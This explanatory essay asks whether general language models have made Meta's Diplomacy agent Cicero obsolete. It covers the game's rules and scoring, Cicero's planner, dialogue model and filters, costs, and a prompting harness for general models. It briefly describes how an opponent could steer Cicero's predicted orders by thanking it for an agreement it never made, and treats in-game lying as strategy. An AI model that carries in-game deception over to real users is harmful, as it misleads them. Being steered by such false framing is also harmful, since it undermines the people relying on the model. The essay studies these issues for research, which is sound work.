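# Have general frontier models made specialised game agents like Cicero obsolete?

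## Diplomacy, Cicero and four meanings of "obsolete"

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. The American designer Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954. It has no dice, and the players spend most of their time talking. Before every turn they bargain in private, offer each other help and plan attacks together. Then the players write secret orders, which need not match their promises.

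*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program that negotiated with people in ordinary English and played about as well as a strong human. The technology company Meta built it only for Diplomacy. By 2025, general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play whole games from a written description of the board, with no special training. Whether that makes Cicero obsolete depends partly on what "obsolete" means. The word has at least four meanings here, so two people could agree on how the newer models play and still give different answers. The four are easier to tell apart with an understanding of what the game demands and how it is scored.

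### How the game works

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. A power may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each supply centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. The powers soon take these, and after that they can grow only by taking centres from each other. A player who reaches 18 centres, a bare majority, wins outright.

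A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and after the fall turn players add or remove units to match the number of centres they hold. Every turn opens with negotiation, in which players "may say anything they wish, and nothing said is binding" (Calhamer, *Introduction to Diplomacy*, 1975). Each player then writes an order for every unit, and all seven reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally has kept a promise.

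The promises matter because all units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone army cannot push out another lone army. It needs support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack.

Suppose a German army is in Burgundy and France orders an army in Marseilles to attack it. The attack is one against one, so neither army moves. If a second French army, in Gascony, supports the attack, France has two against one and the German army must retreat. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) uses this position to teach support. If a German army in Munich also supports the one in Burgundy, the two sides are equal again and the attack fails, even though France has used both its armies in the area.

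France needs a third unit, which has to come from another power. If England orders its army in Belgium, which borders Burgundy, to support the attack from Marseilles, France wins three against two. An Italian army in Tyrolia could help by attacking Munich. Even if that attack failed to take the province, it would cancel Munich's support and leave the army in Burgundy alone against two. But England may promise support and then order its army to stay put, or even to support the Germans. France would find out only when the orders are revealed, too late to respond.

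Goodwill alone is not enough to take Burgundy either, because a support order has to name the exact move it supports. If France tells England that the Marseilles army will attack Burgundy, but sends the Gascony army instead, England's support order has no effect. Useful messages in Diplomacy therefore specify which unit will move that turn, from where and to where, and a player who muddles these details is a bad ally even if the messages are charming.

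Lying is part of the game, and one of Renegade Game Studios' teaching examples involves a lie. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Because the Russian army is still in Prussia, the German army cannot leave Berlin, and the fleet cannot enter.

Even when nobody lies, simultaneous orders force players to guess. Calhamer gives a small example in which Italy owns the supply centres at Tunis and Naples, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet that can reach either. Turkey takes a centre if the fleets head for different ones, but if they head for the same one, they block each other and Italy loses nothing. With nothing else at stake, neither side can do better than toss a coin, because the opponent can exploit any habit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with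 Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of the game without messages, makes the general point that a good player has to be somewhat unpredictable. That player must still be predictable enough for allies to rely on.

The normal game, in which players negotiate freely in private, is called full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players submit orders but send no messages. Most AI research before Cicero dealt with no-press, including *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), which introduced neural networks to the game. Players can still cooperate in no-press, because one power can support another's units. But excelling at it doesn't show whether an agent can persuade other players, which is what Cicero is known for.

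### Keeping score

Most games end with no one on 18 centres. The players agree to a draw, or they reach a date fixed in advance (the end of 1908 in the games Cicero played), and a scoring rule has to turn an unfinished war into numbers. Bakhtin and colleagues used sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* finishes with *C*ᵢ supply centres, the score is

score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² ÷ (sum of every player's *C*²)

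A player who reaches 18 takes 100% and the others get nothing. The table below shows a game in which nobody reached 18. The last column gives the result under draw-size scoring, a common alternative in which all survivors share equally.

| Final centres | Squared | Sum-of-squares score | Draw-size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 64 | 25.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 36 | 14.4% | 20% |
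| 5 | 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 25 | 10% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Because centre counts are squared, the leader here scores four times as much as the players on five centres, with only twice as many centres. Suppose the leader takes one centre from one of them, leaving the players on 11, 8, 6, 5 and 4. The squares add up to 262, and the leader's score rises from 40% to 46.2%. The player on eight slips from 25.6% to 24.4% despite losing no centres. Everyone else therefore has some reason to restrain the leader, even when the leader is attacking somebody else. That reason becomes more pressing near the end of the game. A player on 17 centres, with two rivals on nine and eight, scores about 67%. Taking one more centre raises that score to 100% and reduces the rivals' scores to zero.

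Under draw-size scoring, by contrast, a survivor with one centre scores as much as the leader, and a large power gains more from eliminating a small one than from growing. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) lists both systems as options on webDiplomacy, the site where Cicero played its games. Somebody who plays well under one system may look mediocre under the other, so a score means little unless the reader knows which system was used.

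The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so the average is 1/7, or about 14.3%. Seven copies of the same program would each average that over a long series. One player's score determines the average of the other six. When Cicero averaged 25.8% against people, the other six players shared the remaining 74.2%, an average of about 12.4% each. A score above 14.3% shows that a player did better than their opponents' average. Scores also depend on how good the opponents are, so a middling player can score 30% against beginners.

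### Two ways to build a player

Diplomacy interested AI researchers partly because self-play, the training method that had worked for chess and Go, did not carry over to it. In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program trained this way with enough computing power will approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears once players need each other's help. Copies of a program can settle into conventions that suit one another but baffle people. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, even though those games involved no conversation.

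The number of possible orders also makes Diplomacy difficult. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports an average of 26 valid orders per unit. At that rate, a power with ten units has about 140 trillion possible combinations of orders on a single turn, not counting what the other six players might do.

Meta's Cicero is a bespoke agent, meaning a system designed and trained for one game. It joins a language model, which writes the messages, to a planner, which determines what the messages should achieve. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict the other players' likely orders, then chooses Cicero's moves in response. It also selects a move for Cicero to seek from the player it is messaging, from among those that player might plausibly agree to. Bakhtin and colleagues call this set of planned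 moves an intent, and the language model writes a message to fit it. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away. The planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays its latest plan when the negotiation period ends. Meta used records of human games to develop both the language model and the planner.

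A prompted agent is a general language model that plays from instructions and a text description of the game, with no training on that game by its users. The users supply a harness, the software that connects the model to the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets even fairly small models finish a full-press game. Each turn, it gives the model a list of every legal move and a written account of who holds what, which enemy units and supply centres are near each of its own units, and what everyone ordered on earlier turns. The model writes messages to the other players and then submits orders in the game's usual notation, such as "A Par-Pic" for an army going from Paris to Picardy. If a reply comes too late or contains an illegal order, the harness tries again, and if that fails, it makes the unit hold. The same harness works for any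 model, so a researcher can swap in a new one the day it comes out.

Two things weaken the contrast with Cicero. First, even when users do no training on the game, a general model's original training text very probably included some of the rulebooks and decades of strategy articles on the internet. Second, the harness is itself Diplomacy software. Duffy and colleagues had to write code for rules such as the ban on armies moving into sea spaces, so prompting removes the training for the game but not all the game-specific work.

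Some systems fall between general models and specialised agents. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a general language model with further training on Diplomacy. If such a system beats Cicero, that is good evidence that Cicero's play is outdated, but much weaker evidence that a general model without the extra training would also beat it.

### Four senses of "obsolete"

The boxed edition of Diplomacy is obsolete in one sense but not in another. Working out what happens when some thirty orders conflict is hard. Renegade Game Studios calls it the most challenging part of the rules and ends its rulebook with 22 principles to help. A website does this instantly, so software has made the rulebook and wooden pieces obsolete as a way to resolve orders. Renegade still released a new edition in 2023, presumably because many people prefer to play face to face.

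The most obvious way for Cicero to be obsolete is to be outplayed, meaning that a newer agent gets better results at the same game under the same conditions. The best evidence would come from full-press games in which both agents play and the same scoring rule applies to everyone. The agents should also rotate through the seven powers, because the powers are unequal. Calhamer thought England and Turkey, in the corners, tended to be the strongest, and Germany and Austria the weakest. *DipLLM* provides an example of a direct test, with the new agent in one seat, Cicero in the other six, and 14.3% indicating equal play.

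Duffy and colleagues instead set out to rank general models. They had each one play France against six copies of the same small model and scored it on survival, supply centres held and speed of victory. A higher score indicates that one model handles those opponents better than another does. The scores can't be compared with Cicero's 25.8%, which was calculated with a different formula from games against humans. Luck also makes the ranking uncertain, since the confidence intervals still overlapped after 20 games per model.

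Even a clear win over six Ciceros would not be enough to show that an agent had fully outplayed Cicero. Meta built Cicero to play with people, and an agent could learn to exploit Cicero's habits while failing to earn human players' trust. A full test would also include games against people of roughly the standard that Cicero faced.

Cicero is outpriced if another agent plays equally well for less money. A stronger agent could still fail this test if each game cost too much. If an agent costs *F* to build and *c* per game to run, its total cost per game over *N* games is *F*/*N* + *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that a bespoke agent costs $1 million to build and 10 cents a game to run, while a prompted agent costs nothing to build and $5 a game to run. The bespoke agent becomes cheaper only after about 204,000 games.

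The answer also depends on who is paying. Meta has released Cicero's code and models, so anyone running Cicero today pays none of the original development cost, while a laboratory building another Cicero would have to pay all of it. A general model could therefore cost less than building a new Cicero but more than running the existing one.

The relevant evidence here is the price of a finished game at a given standard of play, along with the data and labour behind it. Duffy and colleagues report that a model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) can complete a game for about $1, but models of that size scored lowest in their tests. Testing o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, cost $250 for 20 games, or $12.50 a game at 2025 prices. Neither figure shows that Cicero has been undercut on price until someone establishes which of these models, if any, plays as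 well.

Cicero's method is superseded if, for the same effort, writing a harness for a general model reliably produces a better new agent for negotiating in Diplomacy or another game. Meta's method was to collect records of human play, train a planner and use it to steer a language model.

Match results do not settle whether Cicero's design is obsolete. A general model might beat Cicero simply because it is far larger. If that model played better still with a planner attached, the result would support Cicero's design even though Cicero lost. The most useful experiment would keep the language model fixed and add or remove the parts of Cicero's design one at a time to see which still improve play. What engineers choose to build is also evidence, but it is weaker because people also choose tools that are convenient or fashionable.

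The hardest claim to prove is that Cicero has no remaining use, because a single good reason to run or study it would refute the claim. There was at least one in 2025, when the *DipLLM* experiments used Cicero as the opponent to measure against. An old program can serve this purpose well long after it has stopped being the best player. Cicero's released version stays the same, whereas companies keep revising and withdrawing their commercial models, which makes results against those models harder to compare over time.

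Cicero may also be useful for safety research. It plans its moves before it writes a message, so a researcher can compare what it planned with what it told the other player. If that comparison is informative and general models offer nothing as good, Cicero could be worth keeping even once general models play better and cost less.

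## What Cicero cost in data, expert labour and engineering

The $1 million development cost in the example above was only an illustration, and Bakhtin and colleagues published no budget. They built Cicero from a large archive of human games, more than 20 neural networks, thousands of messages that Diplomacy experts labelled by hand, and many small rules. The more of this work a prompted agent can skip without playing worse, the stronger the case that Meta's method is obsolete.

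### An archive of human games

Nearly every part of Cicero began with records from webDiplomacy, which licensed 125,261 games to Meta. Players exchanged 12,901,662 messages in 40,408 of those games, or about 320 per game. The other games contained only moves, but they still helped train the networks that predict orders.

The messages were private, so webDiplomacy removed the players' identities and ran software to strip out personal information before handing over the messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes these precautions. Only the authors had access to the messages, and they said they would not release them publicly, but Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) page invited researchers to apply for access to the data.

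Meta's licence for the networks it released rules out commercial use. According to *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to the released code, outsiders can run Cicero and, with enough computing power, repeat its self-play training. But they can't repeat the earlier training on human games without their own archive of games.

### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

Cicero's messages come from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had already learned general English from internet text. Meta fine-tuned the model by training it further on the webDiplomacy messages. For each message, the model received the earlier conversations, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating from 1 to 5, and learned to predict what the sender wrote. During play, the team always entered a rating of 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the top fifth of players instead of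 the average player.

This training teaches a model how Diplomacy players talk, but it doesn't connect their messages to a plan. To make that connection, the team needed an intent for every message in the archive, which the players had never written down. The orders players submitted at the end of the turn were an obvious but unreliable substitute, because a player might have been lying or might have changed plans later in the conversation.

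The team therefore trained another network to infer the intents by predicting players' orders from their messages. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest and trained the network on the remaining "truthful" turns. To find the dishonest-looking turns, they used a language model to estimate how likely a player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

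To label a message, the team cut off the conversation just after it and added an invented exchange in which both players confirmed their orders. Suppose England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium, and France replies that its army is leaving Belgium for Holland. When England asked, it still intended to support an army that stays in Belgium, and cutting off the conversation before France's reply lets the network recover that intent.

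Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages for which they had written the correct orders by hand. A simple version of the network got 77% right. Starting from a network that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, and using the invented agreements raised it to 93%. Removing the suspected lies added only four more points, bringing accuracy to 97%.

The team used these labels to train the final dialogue model to write messages that fit a given intent. Two expert players compared it with two simpler models, also trained on webDiplomacy messages, by rating one unfiltered message from each model in 126 game situations.

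| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intents (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Giving a model the state of the game made the biggest difference to whether its messages fitted the board. Adding intents made only four more of the 126 messages fit the board, but 12 more fit the plan. The two experts had co-written the article and chosen the situations themselves, though they did not know which model had written which message. They rated a message "high quality" only if it was notably better than an average human's.

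The experts also wrote sample opening messages. At the start of a game the model has no conversation to continue, and its first messages varied a lot in style and quality. The team therefore prompted it with two of the experts' messages, inserted into the message history as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the resulting openings 73% of the time.

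### Planning around human habits

During a game, the intents come from the planner, which must predict the other six players' orders. Meta trained a network to imitate human orders, given the board and the conversations. This technique, called behavioural cloning, predicts orders realistically in ordinary situations but is easy to exploit.

Brown and colleagues describe a case in which the network, playing England, put a 94% probability on sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the network now put an 85% probability on Belgium. In the archive, players usually thanked each other for real agreements, so the network had learned to treat thanks as evidence of an agreement, and an opponent could have redirected Cicero's armies by thanking it for an agreement it had never made.

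Cicero avoids this with piKL, a planning algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that players stick to human habits unless they have enough to gain by departing from them. Each player *i* tries to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- πᵢ is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each possible action. An action is a complete set of orders for the turn.
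- π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players.
- uᵢ is the player's expected score if everyone follows these policies.
- τᵢ is the anchor policy, the probabilities that the imitation network gives to the same actions.
- KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. It is the sum, over all actions *a*, of πᵢ(*a*) × ln(πᵢ(*a*)/τᵢ(*a*)), and it is zero when the two policies are identical.
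- λ is the anchor strength, which sets the penalty for departing from habit.

The planner approaches a solution in rounds. In round *t*, it calculates a new policy π′ᵢ for each player and averages it with the earlier ones:

π′ᵢ(*a*) ∝ τᵢ(*a*) × exp(Qᵢ(*a*)/λ)

πᵢ after round *t* = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × (πᵢ after round *t* − 1) + (1/*t*) × π′ᵢ

Here Qᵢ(*a*) is player *i*'s expected score from action *a* if the other players follow their policies from the previous round. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the planner scales the results to add up to 1.

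Suppose a player can either defend, which humans do 80% of the time in this position, or attack, which they do 20% of the time. Defending gives an expected score of 0.15 and attacking gives 0.20, where 1 is an outright win. The odds of attacking rather than defending are then (0.2/0.8) × exp(0.05/λ), which gives these predictions:

| Anchor strength λ | Probability of defending | Probability of attacking |
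|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.03 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The planner predicts that the player will follow human habit when λ is large and choose the best response to the other players when λ is small. If one action's advantage over another equals λ, the odds of the better action are multiplied by about 2.7.

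The prediction at λ = 0.03 is a mixture because a mixture maximises the objective, which is the expected score minus the penalty. Following habit exactly gives an expected score of 0.160 and no penalty. Attacking every time gives 0.200, but the penalty of 0.048 reduces it to 0.152. Attacking 57% of the time gives about 0.178 with a penalty of 0.010, leaving 0.169.

The planner uses several rounds because the value of attacking depends on what the other players do. Suppose the planner predicts after the first round that a neighbour will prepare for the attack, so attacking is now worth only 0.15, the same as defending. The new policy returns to a 20% chance of attacking, and the average over the two rounds is 38%. Cicero runs 256 rounds for each opponent.

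Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation player. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a similar planner with no anchor to human play, and also predicted human moves more accurately.

Cicero uses a refinement from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The planner draws λ at random in each round instead of using one fixed value, to account for uncertainty about whether a player follows habit or calculates. Cicero's six basic values run from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaging the example above over these values gives a 68% chance of attacking.

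The team then adjusted the values by judgement. It raised λ in volatile positions because people had seemed less sensitive to small differences in expected score in those positions. It also multiplied λ by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would expect and play a human-like variety of openings. Cicero chooses its own orders with a λ of just 0.003. In the example, it would defend only if attacking were better by less than about 0.004.

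Private conversations required more engineering. If Cicero plays Italy and discusses an attack with Austria, its forecast of France's moves must not assume that France knows about the discussion. The planner therefore analyses Cicero's relationship with each opponent separately. But the other players may also be coordinating in conversations that Cicero can't see. To allow for this, the planner samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those that resemble coordinated human play.

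### Learning what a position is worth

The planner also needs an expected score for every position it considers. Human games help little here because each has only one final result. The archive contained about 100,000 results, and the result of a game that ends in 1908 is a noisy guide to the value of its position in 1902.

Self-play can supply far more results, and Meta used a human-regularised form of it to keep the program's conventions close to people's. Training starts from networks that have already learned from human games. On every turn, a version of piKL searches for better orders for all seven powers while penalising departures from the human anchor. The program plays a set of these orders and continues from the new position. One network learns to predict the improved orders, and another, the value network, learns to predict the scores they lead to. Because the anchor never changes,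 the program can't drift steadily away from human play.

The copies don't exchange messages, because simulating all their conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The team relied instead on how conversations affect the orders players give. If human players often arrange for a German unit to support a French attack, the two orders will often appear together in the archive. The anchor therefore covers the orders of all seven powers jointly. With 35 options for each power, there are about 64 billion combinations, so the program samples them instead of checking them all.

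Brown and colleagues measured the effect of self-play by replacing Cicero's value network with one trained only on human games. Against six agents that chose their orders by imitating human play, Cicero's average score fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. (Its average against people was also 25.8%, but the two results are unrelated.) Self-play therefore improved on what Cicero could learn from human games alone, though it still needed those games to keep Cicero's play close to human play.

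### Filtering the messages

Even with intents, the dialogue model made mistakes, such as describing moves that never happened or contradicting its own earlier promises. One absurd message could lose Cicero an ally in a live game, so it relied heavily on the filters.

Cicero's largest filter removes nonsensical messages. It consists of 16 classifiers, which are neural networks trained to tell real messages from faulty ones, and Cicero discards a message if any of them scores it above that classifier's threshold. The team had to create the faulty messages. For example, it replaced "Paris" with "Picardy" or deleted part of a conversation so that the next reply no longer made sense. It also used weaker language models to fill in missing words and make up reasons for moves. Some classifiers target particular weaknesses, such as counting and the use of "not".

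To set and test the thresholds, the team used 1,810 messages that experts had marked as sensible or not, and it later collected another 1,457. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages, compared with 90% in the messages used to set the thresholds. In live games they rejected 53% of messages, so the model had to write more than two for each one that passed. The filtering did little to make the conversation blander; in the team's tests, it reduced the median message length by 7%.

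A separate filter checks whether a message contradicts Cicero's plan. It estimates how likely Cicero's intended orders would seem before and after the message, and rejects the message if they become noticeably less likely. In Brown and colleagues' test, it caught 65% of contradictory messages and rejected 24% of the others. Only 20 of the 1,013 test messages were contradictory, so the 65% represents 13 messages and is very uncertain. At those rates, the filter rejects about 18 consistent messages for every contradiction it catches. Losing them may not matter much, since an expert who reviewed rejected messages from five other games thought many were "generic waffle".

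Honest messages can also hurt Cicero, for instance by telling an enemy where it is about to attack. To avoid this, Cicero drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates its own resulting score. If the estimates differ enough, which the team expected to happen about 15% of the time, Cicero discards the three worst messages and picks at random from the others. In a test of 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose an accepted message over a rejected one 62% of the time. A random filter would give 50%, so Cicero's seems useful but far from reliable.

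The remaining checks are simpler. The team compiled about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", that tended to appear in messages with made-up facts about the world outside the game. Other rules block insults, repetition and strings of very short replies. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, these checks rejected 15.5%.

Hand-written rules also help decide when Cicero speaks. A network trained on the archive would have imitated the average player, who sends too few messages; the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many per turn. Cicero therefore tries to write to every other player at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game. Later it also starts conversations when its plan involves cooperation.

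The simulated games don't show that Cicero's intents and message filters made it better at Diplomacy. Against the six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with its nonsense filters and 35.8% without them. A version with neither intents nor any filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the imitation agents, which tended to cooperate with anyone who sent them a lot of friendly messages, whatever the messages said. Removing the filters let Cicero send more messages.

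Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents or filters averaged 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among the seven players. The value of planning was much clearer, because an imitation agent averaged only 4.5% against the same opponents.

Games with people would have been a better test of the intents and filters, but the team didn't try a stripped-down Cicero on human players. In December 2022 the team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that such an agent would probably frustrate people and that they would quickly recognise it as an AI. That is plausible, and the expert ratings support it. Still, nobody knows how much of Cicero's score against people came from the most laborious parts of its dialogue system, so a general model might not need a substitute for all of them.

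### People and computers

The article has 26 authors. Nineteen worked on the algorithms, code and experiments, two collected data, and two managed the team. The other three, Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, supplied Diplomacy expertise and annotation. The project needed expert judgement at many stages, from writing opening messages to deciding what counted as nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues don't say how many hours anyone worked, so the number of authors is only a rough guide to the labour.

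Cicero also built on earlier research by several members of its team, who had already developed piKL and strong no-press agents. The project would have taken much longer without that work. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, wrote in the MetaAI_Official discussion that the team had thought full-press Diplomacy might take ten years.

The supplement describes only part of the hardware. The team trained the dialogue model on 256 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 100,000 steps. The networks that predict orders from conversations used 128 V100s for 250,000 steps, and a network that imitates orders without reading conversations used 32. Brown and colleagues give no number for self-play, but the sample command in *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus* requests 256 GPUs. None of these sources gives the training time in hours or days, so the cost of training cannot be calculated reliably.

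Running Cicero also took a lot of hardware. The team used a machine with eight V100 GPUs. To keep up with fast games, they gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used a seventh to update Cicero's orders. If all seven had eight GPUs, Cicero was using 56 at once. Its 40 games against people took 72 hours, so at that rate each game used about 100 GPU-hours.

A free copy of a specialised program isn't necessarily cheap to run. Even at an assumed price of 10 cents per GPU-hour, a game would cost $10, far more than the 10 cents in the earlier illustration and close to the $12.50 that Duffy and colleagues paid to run o3. Someone willing to wait longer for each message could use fewer machines and pay less.

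### The limits of the finished program

Cicero's planning networks are built for exactly seven powers and a fixed list of 81 locations on the standard map (the 75 provinces, plus separate coasts for some of them). A version of Diplomacy with a different map would therefore need new networks.

Cicero's results against people come from short games, with five-minute negotiation periods and the 1908 cut-off. The team originally planned 24-hour turns, but a single game at that pace can last for months, so they could not have played enough of them. The slower format would probably have been harder for Cicero. In the MetaAI_Official discussion, the team noted that players with a day to negotiate write longer messages and have more time to question a mistake. Cicero's results in fast games are therefore weak evidence of how well it would play in slow ones.

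The more basic limitation is that Cicero considers how a message will affect orders on the current turn, but not how it will affect another player's trust several game years later. The dialogue model usually receives only the last few turns of conversation, so an old promise can be missing from its input. Human players often rely on both trust and past promises when deciding whether to betray an ally.

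Intents keep Cicero's messages close to its plans, but they also restrict what it can plan to say, because they consist only of orders. The planner can have the language model propose an attack on Munich, but it can't direct the model to ask a probing question, explain an earlier betrayal or reveal a secret to win someone's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, including ones that set the tone of a message, but these would have been harder to label in the archive and harder for the planner to choose.

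### Rebuilding Cicero for another game

Some of Meta's work would be useful in another negotiation game, but very little of it would work without changes.

| Part of Cicero | What could carry over | What the new game would need |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Nothing | Many human games, including the conversations |
| Dialogue model | The language model as it was before the Diplomacy training | Fine-tuning on the new game's messages |
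| Intents | The labelling method | A new definition of a plan, and labelled examples to test it |
| Planner | The piKL algorithm | A program that applies the rules, a new anchor policy and new settings |
| Value network | The self-play method | A new description of the game state, and new training |
| Filters | The method of manufacturing mistakes | New mistakes, expert labels, thresholds and word lists |

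The planner is the most portable part. Jacob and colleagues showed that planning with a human anchor also works in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. However, the anchors were trained on large collections of human play. For chess they used existing networks, each trained on about 10 million games, and for Go they trained one on about 73,000 professional games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reuses piKL but first trains a new imitation policy on human data.

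Records of moves are easy to find for popular games, but records of millions of private negotiations, linked to what the negotiators then did, are much rarer, and a newly invented game would have none. This shortage is probably the biggest obstacle to repeating Meta's method, because better engineering can't make up for the missing data.

The team was nonetheless optimistic about other games. In the MetaAI_Official discussion, Brown suggested that a similar approach would do well at Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies. Another member thought that, with enough effort, an agent that could read the rules of any game and play it at an intermediate level might be possible within two or three years. The unsolved problem was turning a written description of a game into something a planner could use. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* called Cicero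 "quite a complicated, specialized AI system" and predicted that somebody would manage without "all these dongles", using a more general model, in the next year or two.

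## What it takes to make a general model play Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues removed nearly all of those "dongles" in August 2025, and the AAAI conference published their work the following March. Their harness has no archive of human games, no planner, no value network and no classifiers to catch foolish messages. The prompts still took months of testing, and much of their text is about Diplomacy.

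The name "zero-data prompting" is only partly accurate for this approach. Nobody has to collect games, label messages or train a network before the model can play, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it probably about Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues also ran many trials and kept the prompts that worked best, so they used data to improve the instructions instead of the model.

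### Turning the board into text

In Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), Duffy recalls that the first version barely worked. The team converted tables of every territory, unit and possible move into lists for the models, and these grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models gave random, often illegal orders. Sam Paech, a teammate, then asked whether a person could play from the same text. A person obviously couldn't, so the team rewrote it as plain summaries of who held what, which territories connected and which moves mattered.

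In the finished harness, an existing open-source game engine keeps track of the board and resolves the orders. The harness turns the engine's data into a short description of each territory the player holds. One published example, for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, lists the neighbouring spaces, the nearest foreign units (all Turkish) with the shortest route to each, and the nearest supply centres that Russia doesn't own. The software works out routes separately for armies and fleets.

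Under each move the fleet could make, the harness also lists the units that could support it. For the move to Rumania, it lists the Austrian army in Budapest. A human player would have to work that out from the map before asking Austria for support.

The published examples contain some errors. The Sevastopol example omits Rumania from the nearby supply centres, although Rumania is one and borders Sevastopol. The Venice example counts Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't. These errors may be only in the illustrations. If the software makes them too, some of the models' bad moves are caused by the harness.

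The list of legal orders leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model has to work out those orders itself. This makes helping an ally harder than attacking alone, which matters because Diplomacy depends on alliances.

Each model keeps a private diary and a list of goals, and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. In the team's benchmark, the models negotiate for three rounds before each set of moves, and all seven send their messages at the same time in each round. Each model then summarises what it has agreed, what it intends to order and whether it means to keep its word. The instructions warn that the model won't have the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so anything important has to go into the summary.

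Cicero plans before it writes messages, but a model in this harness writes a statement of intent after negotiation ends, and nothing forces its orders to match that statement.

Finally, the model has 30 seconds per reply to write out its reasoning and orders. The retries and default holds let an unreliable model finish a game, but some holds may therefore be failures rather than decisions. Even when given the legal orders, the models in the benchmark had between 6% and 14% of their orders rejected. Most made more errors as they acquired more units, though the increase was very small for OpenAI's o3.

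### Coaching the models to attack

The smaller models held their units far too often. A unit that holds captures nothing, so a player who mostly holds will rarely win. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful sets of prompts to change this and tested them on Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

| Prompts | Main change | Holds as a share of Mistral-Small's orders |
|---|---|---|
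| Original | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first, then your allies' | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Holding wastes a turn, and even failed attacks tie down enemies | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Absolute language, a target for captures each turn and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Version 3 included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". It also gave holding a "0% win rate". That is bad advice for a person, because a well-placed defensive line can stop a stronger opponent indefinitely. The exaggeration is useful only because it counteracts the model's habit of holding.

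Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 3 out of 10 games as France with the original prompts and 9 out of 10 with version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres with version 3. If the prompts had made no difference, a gap in wins at least that large would appear in only about 2% of experiments. The improvement is probably real, but ten games with each set of prompts are too few to show how large it is. The opponents were also mostly small models, and constant attacking may work best against players who order their units to hold too often.

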